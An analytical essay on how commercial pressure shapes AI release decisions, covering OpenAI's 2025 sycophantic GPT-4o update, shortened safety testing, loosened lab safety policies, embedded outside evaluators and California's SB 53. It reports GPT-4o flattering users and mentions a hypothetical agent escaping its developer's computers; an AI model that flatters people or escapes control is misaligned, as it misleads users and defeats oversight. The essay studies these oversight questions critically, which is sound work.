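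Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users to compare their responses with everyone else's. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

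The sycophancy came partly from a reward the update added, which was based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied partly on users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal the fault.

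OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Three days of use revealed the sycophancy in GPT‑4o that OpenAI's tests had missed, but the scale of that use was unusual. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer A/B test with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Its expert testers, however, had noticed a problem before the release. OpenAI needed to give their doubts more weight, which would have taken no extra time.

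OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gives some support for a longer trial. In it, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy an agreeable assistant on the first day and regret its advice a month later. To find that out, a company would have to follow the same people for the month and ask about more than whether they liked each answer.

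OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and formally treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models before general release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

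### How much of the case for time survives

Defenders of evidence gates can accept both cases and reply that OpenAI had the wrong evidence. It could have tested for sycophancy in 2025 and run longer tests in 2026. Where nobody knows what to test for, a company can include monitored trial use in the gate, starting with a few users and easily reversible work. If OpenAI had instead left its long-running model unused for 90 days, it would have learned nothing about the model's persistence. OpenAI similarly wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and recommended pairing tests with limited deployment and the ability to pause or roll back.

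If the reply is right, waiting isn't useful in itself, but tests before any real use may still not be enough. Trial use also puts somebody at risk, and a company can't always undo the result, as the public submission showed. Failures become harder to notice if a model can do more without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI benefits from releasing models early, so it has an interest in concluding that early limited release is the best way to learn about them. The conclusion may still be right, but that interest is a reason to decide, before a trial starts, how large it will be and which results would end it. OpenAI published no pass mark for restoring access to its long-running model.

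Elapsed time still matters because running more copies of an agent can't speed up every kind of use. A company can't learn in an hour what an agent does on the third day of a three-day job. It also can't quickly observe effects that develop slowly in people, such as reliance on a flattering assistant.

This gives a company a way to choose a minimum period. Suppose it wants the coding agent to take on jobs that last three days without supervision. In a 14-day trial, one copy can finish four such jobs in a row, and 20 copies can finish 80. If all 80 go well, the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 4% per job. A fault that affects one job in a hundred would have a 55% chance of appearing in 80 jobs. Running more copies would improve both figures, but the trial would still have to last at least three days, plus the time people need to examine the work.

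As jobs get longer, that minimum becomes harder to fit between model versions. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after 69 days. An agent running that version could have finished only two month-long jobs in a row, and its employer would have had about nine days left to use what it learned from them.

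## How commercial and organisational pressure acts on each schedule

If a supplier replaces its model after 69 days and a proper trial takes 60, the customer has at most nine days to use the model after the trial, and somebody will suggest a shorter one. That may be sensible, but the people who suggest it often gain from an earlier start. Companies under schedule pressure change whatever is easiest to change, such as the amount of testing before a ship date, the standard in an evidence gate or the definitions in a waiting period, usually without announcing that they are breaking their own rules.

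### Sources of pressure

Rivals' launches are the most visible source of pressure. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A company that launches second may already have lost the attention of customers and the press.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic's prospectus showed that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of three months' revenue. A six-week delay would take up nearly a quarter of a model's first six months. The share of revenue lost would be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for the older model in the meantime, but some would go to a competitor.

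Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which equals nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. It owes the money whether or not business is good. Its revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, which gives investors another reason to want new models on time.

Staff often take pride in speed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, one employee boasted online that the company had never shipped an update to that line faster. Recruitment can instead encourage responsible practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes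 the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

The last source of pressure is a laboratory's own use of its models, which requires no customers. The newest model may speed up research from the first day, so the laboratory has a reason to shorten any check that comes before internal deployment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed. The answers still matter here because employees who believe a model makes them 12 times as productive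 will be impatient to get it.

### Ship dates and the time left for testing

Testing comes near the end of development, so when the ship date is fixed, earlier delays leave less time for it. A team that planned to finish its model 30 days before the ship date but finishes 20 days late has ten days left for testing, even if nobody has decided that ten days is enough.

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times cited a person who had tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release. They said they had six months for testing, and that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in. Staff and outside groups had days to test later models. Chivers (2025) relayed the report for Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, along with campaigners' concern that OpenAI was racing ahead without proper safeguards.

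OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply could be right, because days are a poor measure of testing for the same reason that they are a poor measure of reliability. But the gain would have to be large. Suppose testers find a certain fault once in 60 days of work on average. Their chance of finding it would be 95% in six months and about 11% in a week. To reach 95% in a week, they would need to do about 26 times as much useful testing each day. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check whether its testing had sped up that much.

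The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran some safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the final model. The company said the checkpoints were essentially identical to the model it launched. Testing a checkpoint saves time because it can begin before training ends, but the results are evidence about the released model only if the later changes didn't make it less safe.

The best-documented case of rushed safety testing came before GPT-4o's launch. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that the safety team squeezed new tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

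The Wall Street Journal, in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), added that a later analysis found the model had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated the persuasion risk as medium, and its policy allowed release at that level. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, people inside the company were still arguing about the result after the model's release.

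The effects of a fixed date are much better documented at NASA. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) identified NASA's promise to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004 as part of the background. NASA was trying to convince the White House and Congress that it could control the station's costs and schedule. Its headquarters distributed a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

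NASA kept the date despite delays in 2002, which left it needing ten flights in less than 16 months. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's fuel tank hit one of its booster rockets. Managers classified this event as less serious than similar earlier ones. A more serious classification could have delayed the following flights. The deadline for explaining the event slipped until after *Columbia* had launched.

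The Board concluded that the date had influenced many decisions before *Columbia*'s last flight, and may have influenced how managers treated both foam strikes. It did not claim that anyone had knowingly traded safety for time. Senior managers told the Board there had been no undue pressure, but many of the people working under them had felt it. So if a company asks only its executives whether a launch date is distorting its testing, they may sincerely give the wrong answer.

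The Board accepted that deadlines are useful, but recommended that NASA regularly check whether meeting them added risk. A software company can build such a check into the schedule by fixing the length of testing instead of the launch date, so a model finished 20 days late launches 20 days late. The company then loses some of the coordination that made a fixed launch date attractive.

### How the standard in an evidence gate moves

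An evidence gate sets no release date, so people who want an earlier release have to influence how the evidence is gathered or judged. They can lower the threshold, choose an easier test or interpret an unclear result generously. Any of these changes may also be a genuine correction, and the same document can contain both corrections and changes made to speed up release.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete accused it of dropping the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards, which it did not need to define in advance. It later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for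 ASL-4.

That was true, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level. The 2025 policy had no such detailed tests for ASL-4. Anthropic had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4 without the tests it had once promised to write beforehand. But it had also applied the costly ASL-3 safeguards without being sure the model required them. A company looking only for the easiest route to release would not have done that.

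In a larger change in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

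OpenAI had adopted a related clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework's tracked capabilities. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, but a model could no longer fail the framework's checks because of it.

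The companies' argument is strongest where one dangerous model is enough to cause the harm. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If Anthropic has an agent that might escape from its computers, OpenAI's release of a similar agent does not make that escape less likely, and two such agents create more risk than one. Each company may also treat another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own, until all of them follow the standard of the least careful developer.

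Karnofsky wants companies to adopt safety commitments early and keep revising them. He suggests that critics judge companies less by the rigour of any one version of a policy than by how often they revise it and whether they resolve the open questions it lists. By that measure, a company improves its policy when it replaces a vague promise with a test, but not when it removes the promise because rivals are moving quickly. Critics can also check whether a company made a change shortly before a model would have failed the old rule, and whether all its revisions loosen the limits.

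Even when a threshold stays the same, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said on the day of the report that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

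Such a disagreement can depend on the threshold's exact wording. Suppose a threshold applies when AI doubles the pace of research. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase. Progress would then be twice as fast overall but only about 1.8 times as fast because of AI, so the company could say either that it had reached the threshold or that it had not. METR's range for the overall speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, would leave even more room for argument.

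Some gates have held despite competition. In February 2025, Anthropic's testers got results suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. TIME magazine's 2026 profile of the company reports that it delayed the release for ten days, until it was satisfied that the model was safe. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January and xAI its Grok 3 in mid-February, so Anthropic had good commercial reasons not to wait. An unclear result was enough to stop this launch for ten days, but we can't tell from the case what the company would have done if the doubt had lasted six months.

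Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own, but a four-month delay is long enough to do serious commercial harm.

### How a waiting period is shortened without breaking it

A breach of a waiting period is easier to detect than a breach of the other two rules, at least for anyone who can see the records. If a company promises not to use a model for 14 days and uses it on day 9, it has broken the promise, and no expert has to interpret a test. Anthropic recorded that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late. It could hardly have measured as precisely how far its safety work fell short of adequate.

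For the same reason, people have more to gain by changing the terms. When its evaluations ran late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them, though it had a good reason. Under the 14-day rule, the company decides which models advance the frontier, which work is exempt and when training is finished.

The start of the waiting period may be the easiest part of a calendar schedule to move. A laboratory can keep improving a model in stages for months, and it could start the wait after an early stage while later ones continue. It could also let an unfinished version help with research before the wait begins. A rule that counts from the end of training would allow both, unless it also specifies which version it applies to and bars the use of earlier ones.

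The pressure to do this depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research would go r times as fast with the new model as with the older one that staff can still use, waiting W days sets research back by W × (1 − 1/r) days of work at the new speed.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
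| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A company loses little by keeping to the rule when each model is only slightly better than the last. It loses most when a new model greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei most wants the rule to apply. A company that easily keeps to 14 days in 2026 has therefore not shown that it would keep to 90 days once the gains are larger.

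New models may also arrive before the long waits for earlier ones end. METR's report listed three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express. With a 90-day wait for each, the first model's wait would not have ended by the time the second finished training. Researchers would always have had a better model they weren't allowed to use, and therefore a reason to argue that the newest one was not significantly more capable.

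If a company combines an evidence gate with a waiting period, people will put the most pressure on whichever condition is causing the delay. A coding agent that makes 40 merges a day will complete a 14-day wait before it reaches 1,500 clean merges, so its manager has more reason to dispute what counts as harmful. At 400 merges a day, the agent can reach 1,500 clean merges first, and the dispute is more likely to be about when the 14 days began.

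### Anthropic's prospectus and its share price

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, 11 days before Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day rule. A prospectus is useful evidence about pressure because a company must tell investors what might reduce its profits. But lawyers also list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus does not show how the company will act.

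Anthropic warned that its precautions might let less constrained rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft of the company's IPO filing for Reuters. They report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic said new models drive customers' use and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. The draft also described the returns on safety spending as uncertain. Anthropic had said separately that safety work accounted for about 6% of its AI research computing during one week it sampled in July.

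In its public filing, Anthropic acknowledged that using AI in its own research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless AI takes over improving AI. If his reading is right, the company was telling investors that its business depends on the process Amodei wants to limit. The two positions are compatible if a law limits every company equally, but much harder to reconcile if Anthropic has to limit itself before its rivals do.

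Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to demand a faster schedule, because Anthropic's founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. Investors can still exert pressure, because a fall in the share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares.

On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. Someone could take this as proof that investors reward caution. Several other facts make that hard to conclude:

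- *The delay was old news.* Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed it on 26 October. Investors learned more details on 30 November, but not that the company was delaying.
- *Index funds had to buy.* Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that the shares joined a major index at the close of trading that same day. Funds that track the index had to buy them whatever they thought of the essay. Tech Trenches put the rise at about 7% that morning, so more than half of it came later in the day.
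- *The price was already swinging widely.* It was only the seventh day of trading. The shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and had recovered by 24% before the announcement. On 3 December they rose another 8.3%.
- *Few shares were available to trade*, which can make any burst of buying move the price further.

Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by estimating how a share moves with the market, over perhaps a hundred days or more, and then looking for an unusual movement on the day of the news. Anthropic had only six earlier trading days to compare with. Even a good estimate would show only how investors expected the announcement to affect profits. They might have liked the delay because they thought it was too short to matter, or because they expected a new law to burden smaller competitors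 more than Anthropic.

### Commitments and the people who can change them

A written commitment lets outsiders compare what the company promised with what it later does, though it doesn't remove the pressure. It has to record the details that people are likely to change. The company with the coding agent could keep such a record.

| Rule | How someone could weaken it | Record that would show the change |
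|---|---|---|
| The agent merges alone by day 30 | The new version arrives on day 20, leaving ten days for tests | Planned and actual days of testing |
| No more than 2 serious faults in 500 merges | Someone relabels the third serious fault as minor | The original rating, and the name and reason behind each change |
| No merging alone before day 30 | Someone counts from installation instead of the first reviewed merge | A starting date and version, filed before the wait begins |

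A record helps only if people can find it. Anthropic's main list of changes to its policy did not clearly mention that the company had altered the ASL-4 promise, so a reader comparing the summaries would have missed it. A marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss the change, as Obsolete acknowledged in a correction.

Who may approve a change also matters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The authority's members could then refuse an exception without missing their own targets. In the company with the coding agent, the manager who promised unreviewed merging for day 30 should not be the person who approves it.

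AI laboratories have partly separated safety decisions from commercial pressure. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects directors who are to make up a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he sees more as a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Board approval is better than approval by a product team, but the board and the founders are still responsible for the company's commercial success.

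### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the evaluators' task as checking whether a company follows its stated practices, including during training. Evaluators inside the company could see that a test had been shortened by two weeks, or that a model had been put to work during its waiting period. Evaluators have received varying levels of access.

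| Evaluator | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
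| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those at OpenAI. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused, so readers can know that something is missing.

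The evaluators' independence is another difficulty, because the companies choose them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it free use of their models.

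METR's November report on Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn with deep access. It came from a separate project that began on 12 August, before the promise of embedded evaluators, and lasted about 11 weeks. METR examined data on training and on unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

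Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also gives METR's reasons for caution. The index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

METR's most important finding for scheduling was that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR had compared the public version with the private one and with other internal data. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and found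 that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A reader who had only Anthropic's own reports would have had a weaker basis for judging either the acceleration or the risk.

Readers of METR's November report also had to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The concern about other developers is a real safety concern, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one. If an evaluator can describe the effect of a redaction, as METR is now allowed to, readers have some protection against a company that uses safety as an excuse.

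None of these agreements lets an evaluator stop a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its findings and listed its shares ten days after that. Evaluators can make it embarrassing for a company to ignore evidence, but only a decision-maker inside the company or a law can make it delay a release.

### What law can add

A law can remove the strongest excuse for weakening a commitment, which is that competitors have not made the same one. If every frontier developer the law covers must wait 60 days, none falls behind the others by waiting. They would still compete with developers the law doesn't cover, and each would still have a reason to cheat if it expected not to be caught.

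California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. A company could once abandon a voluntary promise and face only criticism, but it now breaks the law if it ignores its published framework. However, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

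Companies also write the frameworks. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and fears that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for their real decisions. A company could then relax the more demanding policy without changing the legally binding one.

Commercial pressure also acts through lobbying, since companies help shape the laws that will bind them. In his November essay, Amodei called for a federal law that would set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas. But according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent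 risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. After the draft became public, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws.

A waiting period would be easier to enforce than that draft's emergency power, because a regulator would have to prove only that a company had used a particular model too soon. The regulator would need access to the company's computing logs, a legal definition of when training ends, and a penalty larger than what the company gained by using the model early.
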